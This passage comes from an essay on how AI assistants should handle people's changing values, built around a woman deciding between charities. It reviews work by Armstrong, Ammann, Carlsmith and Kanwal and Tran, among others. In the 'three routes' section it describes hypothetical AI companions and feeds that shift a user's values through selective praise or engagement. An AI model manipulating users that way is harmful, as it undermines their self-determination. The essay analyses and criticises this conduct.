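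Vinding notes that his view is compatible with objective moral truth. People have discovered many truths about the universe that nobody could have extrapolated from their preferences, and moral truths might be similar. If so, there could be a fact about where Ruth *ought* to send her money, but it would be a fact about morality, and she might never want to send it there.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that people can't forever aim to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions. They have to create themselves actively, often here and now. If Ruth has several candidate ideal selves, the actual Ruth has to choose which to heed, because asking her ideal self only raises the question again. She can still misjudge how to get what she already values, and she can decide to give a great deal of weight to what she would think after a year of study.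 But on this view that weight comes from her decision to defer, so an assistant can't cite her ideal self as a higher authority when she objects.

Deliberation can be useful even if Ruth's choice creates the answer. Reading the essays first may reveal a mistake, or show her that one option conflicts with something she cares about more. If reading them rules out neither option, tossing a coin would be no less accurate than consulting an imaginary Ruth.

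### Extending the preferences she already has

Armstrong tried a more conservative approach that starts from the actual person. According to the Future of Life Institute (2019), in his 2019 research agenda the AI does most of the work of inferring preferences, while people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the procedure for combining the results into an "adequate" utility function.

The procedure starts with what Armstrong calls partial preferences. A partial preference is a comparison, within a person's own mental model, between two versions of a situation that differ in one respect. "I'd rather be rich than poor" and "this is much worse if people are watching" are examples. The procedure identifies these preferences, including some that the person would have only on considering a simple hypothetical. It groups similar ones and generalises them to cases the person hasn't considered,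 then gives each a weight and adds them up. Meta-preferences, such as Ruth's wish not to come to enjoy management, can change the weights.

Suppose Ruth has two relevant partial preferences. She would rather save more lives than fewer, with a weight of 3, and she would rather help people she knows than people she doesn't, with a weight of 4. If a gift to nets satisfies only the first and a gift to the town only the second, the town scores higher, 4 to 3. But Ruth also has a meta-preference that familiarity should count for less. If the procedure lets this meta-preference halve the second weight, nets score higher, 3 to 2. If it lets a meta-preference reduce a weight by at most a fifth, the town still scores higher, 3.2 to 3.

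No fact about Ruth's mind determines how strong a meta-preference should be in such a formula, so the designers have to decide. Armstrong accepts this and aims for a result that is adequate rather than elegant, in which any reasonable set of choices avoids disaster. Suppose an AI proposed to end all human contact because contact is sometimes painful. Most people's partial preferences count heavily against total loneliness, so any sensible weighting would reject the proposal. This is a good argument for cases like loneliness and torture, but for Ruth, nets and the town are close enough that reasonable weightings disagree, so the outcome depends on which weighting the designers choose.

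*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory and underdefined preferences. After the exercise, its author suspected that there may be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences. One reader of the agenda concluded, more radically, that once designers have specified the procedure and a model of the person, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against. Armstrong preferred to say that people lack *consistent* preferences and that the AI should look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions. The reader's conclusion is too strong for cases where Ruth's attitudes all agree, since a procedure that had her welcoming torture would plainly be wrong about her. Where her attitudes conflict or she has none, it is hard to say what the AI would be approximating.

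The procedure also describes a person at roughly one time. If we run it on Ruth at 30, it gives a tidier version of her preferences at that age and extends them to questions she hasn't faced. It doesn't forecast what she will want at 55. Whether the result should still bind her then is the old question about authority.

### When a concept comes apart

Armstrong's later work on concept extrapolation deals with a related difficulty. A system learns a concept from examples in which several features always occur together, then meets a case in which they separate. In one test from his company, Aligned AI, a classifier trains on photographs of smiling faces with the word "happy" printed on them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad". It then sees a smiling face marked "sad". The training labels fit a rule about faces and a rule about words equally well. Armstrong proposes that the system detect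 that the two rules now give different answers, keep both as candidates, and then act cautiously or ask a person which one was intended.

There is an answer for the photographs because the people who made the test had faces in mind. In some court cases, it is less clear that there is an answer. The American Constitution has protected people against unreasonable searches since 1791, when searching someone's home meant going inside. By the 1920s, the police could listen to a telephone call from outside the house. The Supreme Court ruled in 1928 that wiretapping was not a search because nobody had entered the property. It reversed that position in 1967, reasoning that the Constitution protects people's privacy. The people who wrote the rule had never needed to separate entry from loss of privacy, so they probably had no view about which mattered.

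Ruth's concept of her town could split in the same way. At 30, her neighbors are also the people she sees every day and the people who have helped her. If by 55 most of her friends have moved away and strangers live on her street, "help my town" could mean helping either group. An assistant that noticed the split could ask her which group she means. Her answer would report an existing preference if she had always cared about the friends, as it does with the photographs. But if she had never distinguished the two groups, the question would prompt her to form a preference, and its wording might influence which one she formed. Asking is still better than letting the assistant choose silently, because the decision is hers.

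### Learning moral change from old books

Changes in whole societies offer much more data than one person's life. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to make an AI learn the course of moral change from history, so that it wouldn't lock in today's moral blind spots. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents. For each of the nine centuries, they trained a small and a large language model on that century's texts, to stand in for the people of the time. They compared the models' values along 19 dimensions, using 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, principles and worldviews.

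An AI system then moves through the centuries, learning from each stand-in's preferences between pairs of replies. One challenge measures how closely the AI follows the values of the century it has reached. Another measures how close it comes to the values of later centuries. In the third, the stand-ins also learn from the AI, and the score measures how close the stand-ins come to the values that people later held.

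Qiu and colleagues compared systems that simply adopt the latest century's preferences with systems that forecast the next step. A first-order forecast continues the latest change in a straight line, and a second-order one also allows the change to speed up or slow down. If approval of some practice went from 20 to 30 to 50, the first would predict 70 and the second 80. They trained the systems with RLHF and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. These are the best scores for each approach, where higher is better:

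| | Anticipating later values, RLHF | Anticipating later values, DPO | Influencing the stand-ins, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the latest values | 23.3 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| First-order forecast | 27.2 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Second-order forecast | 29.5 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

Forecasting helped with RLHF, but a system that made no forecast scored highest at anticipating later values. Second-order forecasts did best when the AI could influence the stand-ins, although with RLHF the forecasting systems damaged the models so badly that the researchers couldn't score them. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive. They also report that their stand-ins had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values, and that the texts, almost all in English, lack cultural diversity. Another problem is that they built every stand-in from Llama 3, a modern model already trained on text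 about later centuries, so even the thirteenth-century stand-in contained some information about the abolition of slavery.

Even with better data, a system could learn the trend in values perfectly without showing that the trend had to go that way. Europe had one Reformation and one Enlightenment, and nobody can rerun the centuries in a different order to see whether the same values emerge. The scores also treat closeness to later values as progress, which Qiu and colleagues chose deliberately to avoid assuming which direction is better. But if a later century had brought slavery back, a system that predicted its return would have scored higher than one that didn't, whether people came to accept it through argument, propaganda or force.

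## Judging how values change instead of where they end

One can judge how a person's values change instead of forecasting where they will end up. Even if Ruth's assistant has no end point to aim at for her giving at 55, its actions still affect her every week, and some are plainly worse than others. She also already has views about them. At 35, she may have no idea whether she will come to favour nets or the town, but be quite sure that she doesn't want anyone to trick her into either.

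### The value change problem

In *Premise one*, the first argument in a series of essays on what she calls the value change problem, Ammann (2023) argues that human values are malleable. People begin life with a very incomplete picture of the world, so they keep meeting situations they have no stance on, and any stance they then adopt is new. This resembles Vinding's argument but doesn't depend on how much a brain can store.

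Ammann counts something as a genuine change of values only if the person could have gone another way, as with an unformed preference. A child who hates violence may become a pacifist, but she argues that the same child could just as well grow up to support a strong state, believing that its monopoly on force keeps violence down. If both outcomes are possible, the child's early attitude didn't determine the later stance. This is her reply to the objection that the later stance was there all along in a latent form.

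She also considers the objection that only shallow values change. A man who learns to love poetry may have valued pleasure all along and found a new source of it. Similarly, one could say Ruth always wanted to do good and only changed her mind about how. This kind of description fits almost any change if the underlying value is vague enough, and like her rule about doing the most good, it doesn't settle the choice between nets and the town.

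She next argues that whether a change in values is legitimate depends on how it comes about. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks until he loves the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Both end up loving jazz, so the new value can't explain why Elsa's case is worse. She proposes self-determination as the criterion, which includes whether the person could have slowed, stopped or redirected the process. Daniel directed his own change by acting on an inkling of a value he couldn't yet appreciate. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration and argues that it is a rational way to acquire values.

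A third person, Finley, has no view on jazz until a recommender system shows her many videos about it, and within weeks she is obsessed. The paper treats this case as neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. It offers the criterion as a starting point and proposes testing it on parenting and education, where it looks weakest because few children choose to go to school.

The two parts of the criterion can also conflict. Suppose a man addicted to alcohol checks into a clinic that will keep its doors locked for a month, whatever he says. He chose the process freely, but he can't stop it once it starts. Most people would accept this, which suggests that a free and informed choice at the beginning can sometimes make up for being unable to stop later. Such a choice would do much less to justify an assistant that Ruth switched on at 30 and couldn't redirect until she was 60.

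*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* therefore holds that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant that kept Ruth's values exactly as they were when she was 30 would meet the first requirement but fail the second.

### Drift, volition and transformation

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues contrast changes in values that come from learning or reasoning with changes that come from drift, volition or transformation, which leave a person no better informed. They don't define the last three terms separately, but everyday examples can illustrate them. Ruth may grow fonder of her street without deciding to (drift), practise an art in order to appreciate it better (volition), or be changed by having a child (transformation). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also worry about preferences that adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment,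 as when a woman stops wanting a career because nobody will let her have one.

These labels describe a change but don't settle whether it is acceptable. Many friendships begin as drift, and a person can deliberately change her values on a swindler's advice.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose aligning a general-purpose assistant with the standards of its role instead of its user's preferences. A good assistant allows for the possibility that it is wrong about what the user wants. If the user faces a hard choice between options that neither of them can rank, it helps her choose well and stays agnostic about which is best. It lets her values grow through acceptable kinds of exploration, reflection, volition "or even drift", without manipulating or restricting her. It also respects other people, so it refuses to help her harm them. The people affected should negotiate these standards.

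They argue that this is closer to current practice than it sounds. People who compare chatbot replies for RLHF mostly judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, which are standards for a role rather than what the raters want for themselves.

The proposal improves the question about the town's letters. One can ask what a decent secretary would do with the mail, which people already know a fair amount about, instead of calculating which future Ruth would give the higher score. But much depends on what counts as "acceptable". Custom gives little guidance on the hardest cases, because no secretary has ever read one woman's mail, managed her money and answered her questions for thirty years while doing the same for millions of others.

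### Five limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran try to state which changes in a person's preferences are acceptable, in a form that a system could compute. They treat the assistant as a controller whose actions help steer those preferences, and they limit how it may steer them. They divide preferences into four layers. At a given moment, Ruth may want to go home early, have the goal of finishing an inspection, think of herself as a site engineer, and value being useful to others. These can conflict, and a system that satisfies whichever is easiest to observe will tend to serve her wish to go home early.

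The model is a relative of the DR-MDP, with more parts:

$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

Here $x$ is the outside world, $\theta$ is the person's layered preferences and $b$ is her beliefs. The AI chooses the action $a$, and its makers choose $m$, the design of the interaction, such as how many messages appear on a screen. Separating $a$ from $m$ helps to assign responsibility. When Ruth never sees the town's letters, the cause is $a$ if the assistant filtered them out and $m$ if the product displays only three messages a day.

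The system then tries to improve her well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five conditions:

- Inner coherence limits how much conflict the system may create between the layers of her preferences.
- Reflective endorsement requires that she should not, by the preferences she has at the end, strongly prefer some other course that was readily available.
- Bounded influence limits how far her preferences may move from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
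- Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors behind her preferences do not grow, on average.
- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to protect her ability to shape her own future, and more so the less certain it is about what she wants.

Kanwal and Tran say that these conditions are not uniquely correct, and they leave open the tolerances, the baseline and how to measure distance. Some of the choices they make cause problems. Reflective endorsement depends on the last self's judgment, so it has the same weakness as the final reward objective, under which the converted Bob approves of his conversion.

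The measure of influence has a gap that matters for unformed preferences. At each step $t$, it compares the average preferences under the AI's policy $\pi$ with the average under the baseline $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(E_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Suppose 0 means that Ruth is undecided, positive numbers mean that she favours the town, and negative numbers mean that she favours nets. Without the assistant, she would stay at 0. With it, she ends up at either +4 or −4 with even odds, depending on which appeal she happens to open first. The average is still 0, so $\Delta(t)$ is 0 even though the assistant has turned her from undecided to committed. Comparing the whole spread of outcomes instead of the averages would detect this influence.

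### Three routes to the same preference

In each of three imagined lives, Ruth comes to prefer the town. At 55, she holds the preference equally firmly in all three and gives the same reasons for it.

In one life, she takes a course on local history at 45 because she suspects she has been missing something about the place. The tutor, an AI program, gives her the best arguments on both sides, and she changes her mind within a year. In another, an AI companion responds warmly whenever she talks about her town, praises her loyalty, and responds flatly when she mentions nets. It tells her nothing false about either cause, and she changes her mind in two years. In the last, a news feed tracks her clicks on local stories and shows her slightly more of them each month for ten years. Every story is true, and nobody intends to change her.

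| | Tutor | Companion | News feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did she steer the change? | Yes | Partly | Hardly |
| Does she approve at 55? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did her wants stay in harmony on the way? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total movement from the baseline | 40 | 38 | 22 |
| Did she avoid new factual errors? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would a good assistant act like this? | Yes | No | Probably not |

Her approval at 55 doesn't help us compare the lives, because she approves in all of them. Judging by inner coherence would favor the companion over the tutor, because the tutor made her feel torn for months while the companion kept her comfortable.

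The limit on influence gives the strangest result. A budget of 30 would forbid the tutor and the companion but allow the news feed, even though each moves her 4 points from where she would otherwise have been. The formula adds up her distance from that baseline every year, so earlier changes count more. The tutor moves her all 4 points in the first year, for a ten-year total of $4 \times 10 = 40$. The companion moves her 2 points in each of the first two years, for $2 + 4 \times 9 = 38$. The feed moves her 0.4 points a year, for $0.4 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 10) = 22$.

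Kanwal and Tran add a second limit, meant to control the speed of change, but as written it caps her distance from the baseline at any moment. That distance peaks at 4 in all three lives, so the cap permits all of them or none. An actual limit on speed, set at one point a year, would again allow only the feed. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right baseline may be a human tutor, and the AI tutor would hardly have moved her compared with a human one. But somebody must already have recognised the course as education, and the companion as something else, to choose that baseline.

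Epistemic integrity rules out the feed, which left Ruth believing that hardship in her town was more common than it is, but it doesn't rule out the companion. That leaves self-determination and the standards of a good assistant, and self-determination rules the companion out only partly. Ruth could have logged off on any evening, and she knew that the companion was praising her. But she didn't know that it praised her selectively, so being able to change course was of little use to her because she didn't know that anything was influencing her.

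A further test would be whether the process responds to reasons. If the case for nets had been much stronger, the tutor's course would probably have left her favouring nets, while the companion and the feed would still have led her to favour the town. This test separates the tutor from the other two without deciding which cause is better. But a change can be legitimate without passing it. If Ruth had moved to a street with unusually kind neighbours, she might have come to favour the town with just as little regard for the reasons, and hardly anyone would object. The feed is more troubling than the street because a company runs it, earns money from her clicks, and could have told her what it was doing.

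### Standards that change too

Standards of legitimacy are values too, so they can also change. At 30, Ruth thinks flattery is an unacceptable way to change someone. After ten years with the companion, she may see it as ordinary kindness. Anyone who would judge the change by the younger Ruth's standard has to explain why that standard takes priority. Any principle that explains this is another value, which might change too, so the objection leads to a regress.

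One reply is to treat Ruth's standard like a constitution, which often contains rules for its own amendment. A change in her standard counts only if it came about in a way that her existing standard allows. Since that standard forbids flattery, she can't lose it through flattery. This deals with the companion but not with slow change. Suppose that each year Ruth is willing to accept a standard 3% looser than her current one. After thirty years, her standard is $0.97^{30} \approx 0.40$ times as strict as when she began, even though the standard she held at the time allowed each change.

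Fixing the original standard would prevent that slide, but it would also prevent improvement, because it would lock in how we judge changes in values, even if the values themselves could still change. Many people once thought beating children was a proper way to teach them. Freezing the standards of that time would have protected a method of changing people that most of us now reject.

Having the people affected negotiate the standards, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want, would partly solve this problem, because the companion would have to change all of those people before it could change the standards. This is real protection while people have different friends and read different things, but it weakens if they all use the same companion.

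A better reply is that the rival proposals face the same regress. Someone who wants to serve Ruth's final preferences, or those of her ideal self, also relies on a judgement about which self should count, and that judgement could change too. So the objection gives no reason to go back to judging end points, though it does show that we can't expect to find a neutral standard that nobody has to defend. People who start from different standards still condemn what the cult did to Elsa. They are more likely to disagree about cases like the news feed, where somebody has to decide and be ready to revise the decision.

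### Old birds and poultry-keepers

The regress would also end if there were an objective standard that everyone ought to follow. C. S. Lewis thought there was one, and in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) he argued that without it, influencing other people's values is tyranny. He imagines a generation that gains scientific mastery over human nature, so that a few people, "the conditioners", can decide what all later generations will value. Older teachers, he says, passed on a standard that bound them too, as grown birds teach young birds to fly. The conditioners are bound by no standard and treat the young as a poultry-keeper treats chickens, for purposes the birds know nothing about. Carlsmith examines this argument in an essay on AI and control.

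Carlsmith takes the possibility of an objective morality seriously, but he points out that the unpleasantness of doing without one isn't evidence for it. If it doesn't exist, Lewis's objection applies to far more people than the conditioners. A father who teaches his son to be brave would be imposing his own will on the boy, as would a teacher or a friend.

Carlsmith argues that some people have no endorsed view before the influence begins, so we can't always follow the natural rule of influencing people only in ways they would endorse. A parent deciding whether to teach a small child to share might wonder if the child is at heart a follower of Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness. Plausibly, the child isn't yet anything definite at heart. Carlsmith compares such a child to clay that somebody has to shape, at least in part, and thinks adults remain partly like this and go on shaping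 one another. Ruth's view on giving at 55 is unformed in the same way. The assistant can ask her how she wants it shaped, but she may not have a view about that either.

Carlsmith answers Lewis mainly by distinguishing between creating a person and altering one. Suppose you can create either Alice, who would care only about making paperclips, or Bob, who would love joy. If you create Bob, you haven't broken into Alice's house and changed her brain, and Bob is as free as anyone else to act on what he loves. Carlsmith grants that this doesn't remove every worry about shaping the future's values. The distinction does little to address the worry about AI assistants, because a child who grows up talking to one fits neither case. She already exists, so the assistant isn't creating her, but she has no settled values for it to violate.

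Lewis's concern about numbers still applies even if he is wrong about objective value. Parents shape their children without an agreed standard, but there are many parents, they disagree with one another, and their children leave home and meet people who were taught something else. If a few companies supplied the assistants that most children talk to, one set of defaults could reach a whole generation, and those children would have fewer different upbringings to compare with their own. Applying a rule to each child's case separately would not reveal this loss of variety.

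### Clauses for Ruth's assistant

Suppose Ruth at 30 wants her instructions to govern how she changes, because she can't know where she will end up. She might begin by giving each instruction a date and a reason:

> Signed at 30. Turn down management jobs, because I expect to hate them. If I seem to stop hating the idea, ask me.

This takes her an evening of thought, and it lets the assistant distinguish an instruction that rests on a forecast from one she means as an ideal. It will fail if the reason she writes down isn't her actual reason. In the kidney experiment, people's accounts of what had influenced them didn't always match their choices. Writing a value down can also distort it. If she records "a tenth of my income", she may come to care more about hitting the tenth than about what the money does, a danger some philosophers call value capture. The date shouldn't cancel anything automatically.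 If her medical directive lapsed after ten years and she fell gravely ill in the eleventh, she would have no directive when she needed it.

She can also arrange for someone to ask her again:

> Every three years, ask me about each instruction without reminding me of my last answer. Change the instruction only if I give the same new answer twice, a month apart.

The second question is meant to filter out wavering. Suppose Ruth's view is settled, but she departs from it at random one time in five. Over ten rounds of asking, an assistant that acted on single answers would have an 89% chance of wrongly changing an instruction at least once ($1 - 0.8^{10}$). Requiring two matching answers reduces this to 34%, and requiring three reduces it to 8%. But if she has really changed her mind and wavers just as often, she gives the new answer twice in a row only 64% of the time, and three times in a row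 51% of the time. A stricter rule may therefore hold her longer to something she no longer believes, so she should stay free to change an instruction on her own initiative.

The question can shape her answer, as Kanwal and Tran also warn, and so can an assistant that has chosen her reading for three years. It would be better for someone other than the assistant to ask her, after showing her what it had filtered out.

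For money, where her preference is likely to be unformed, she could insist on actions she can undo:

> Give year by year. Sign no pledge for longer than a year unless I approve it.

This hurts the charity, because it can't plan on her money. If she went further and held the money back until she was sure, people who needed nets in the meantime would go without. Some refusals are also irreversible. A job that the assistant turns down when she is 35 won't be available when she is 36. Even a gift that is financially reversible may change her in ways that aren't. Research that *Constructive Alignment* cites found that choosing something can make people value it more, mostly when their preference was already weak or uncertain. A trial gift to the town could therefore create the preference it was supposed to test. She may also be less content with choices she can still change, as Gilbert and Ebert's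 photographers were with their prints.

Limits on influence are harder to write, because Ruth has to name the kinds of influence she means:

> Show me six appeals a year, chosen at random from a list you don't control. Keep a record of whatever you hide from me. Don't argue for what you predict I will want.

This replaces her original instruction to ignore every appeal but one, so she must give up some peace and quiet. She also loses some good advice, since an assistant that has noticed how much she would enjoy helping the library can't tell her unless she asks. The clause will probably miss some kinds of influence, because it doesn't cover the assistant's tone of voice or which news it reads to her at breakfast. Whoever compiles the list also gains some of the power that the assistant loses. An outside auditor could help by comparing many users whose assistants have different settings. The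 auditor would have to compare how widely users' views spread, as well as the averages, to catch influence that pushes people in opposite directions.

Finally, she can write down how she is willing to change:

> You may argue with me and introduce me to people, but don't flatter or frighten me. If I start to care less about strangers, show me this page once, then do as I ask.

In Armstrong's agenda, meta-preferences like these change the weights of her other preferences, but here they restrict what the assistant may do. The drawback is that a woman of 30 makes rules for someone whose problems she can't picture. A strict ban on frightening her might keep the assistant from telling her bluntly, at 52, that she needs to see a doctor about a lump. She will also leave gaps, because she can write rules only about changes she has thought of, and people tend to overlook changes for the worse. The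 most likely failure, which is also the one behind the regress objection, is that the assistant's charm leads her to enjoy flattery and she then deletes the sentence that forbids it. She could require a three-month wait and a talk with a friend before any change to this clause, though that would only slow the process down.

The words "and then do as I ask" let the later Ruth decide, which seems right while she is competent. But by the time the medical directive applies, she can't ask for anything, so the assistant has to follow the last version she confirmed. Asking her regularly makes it more likely that this version is recent.
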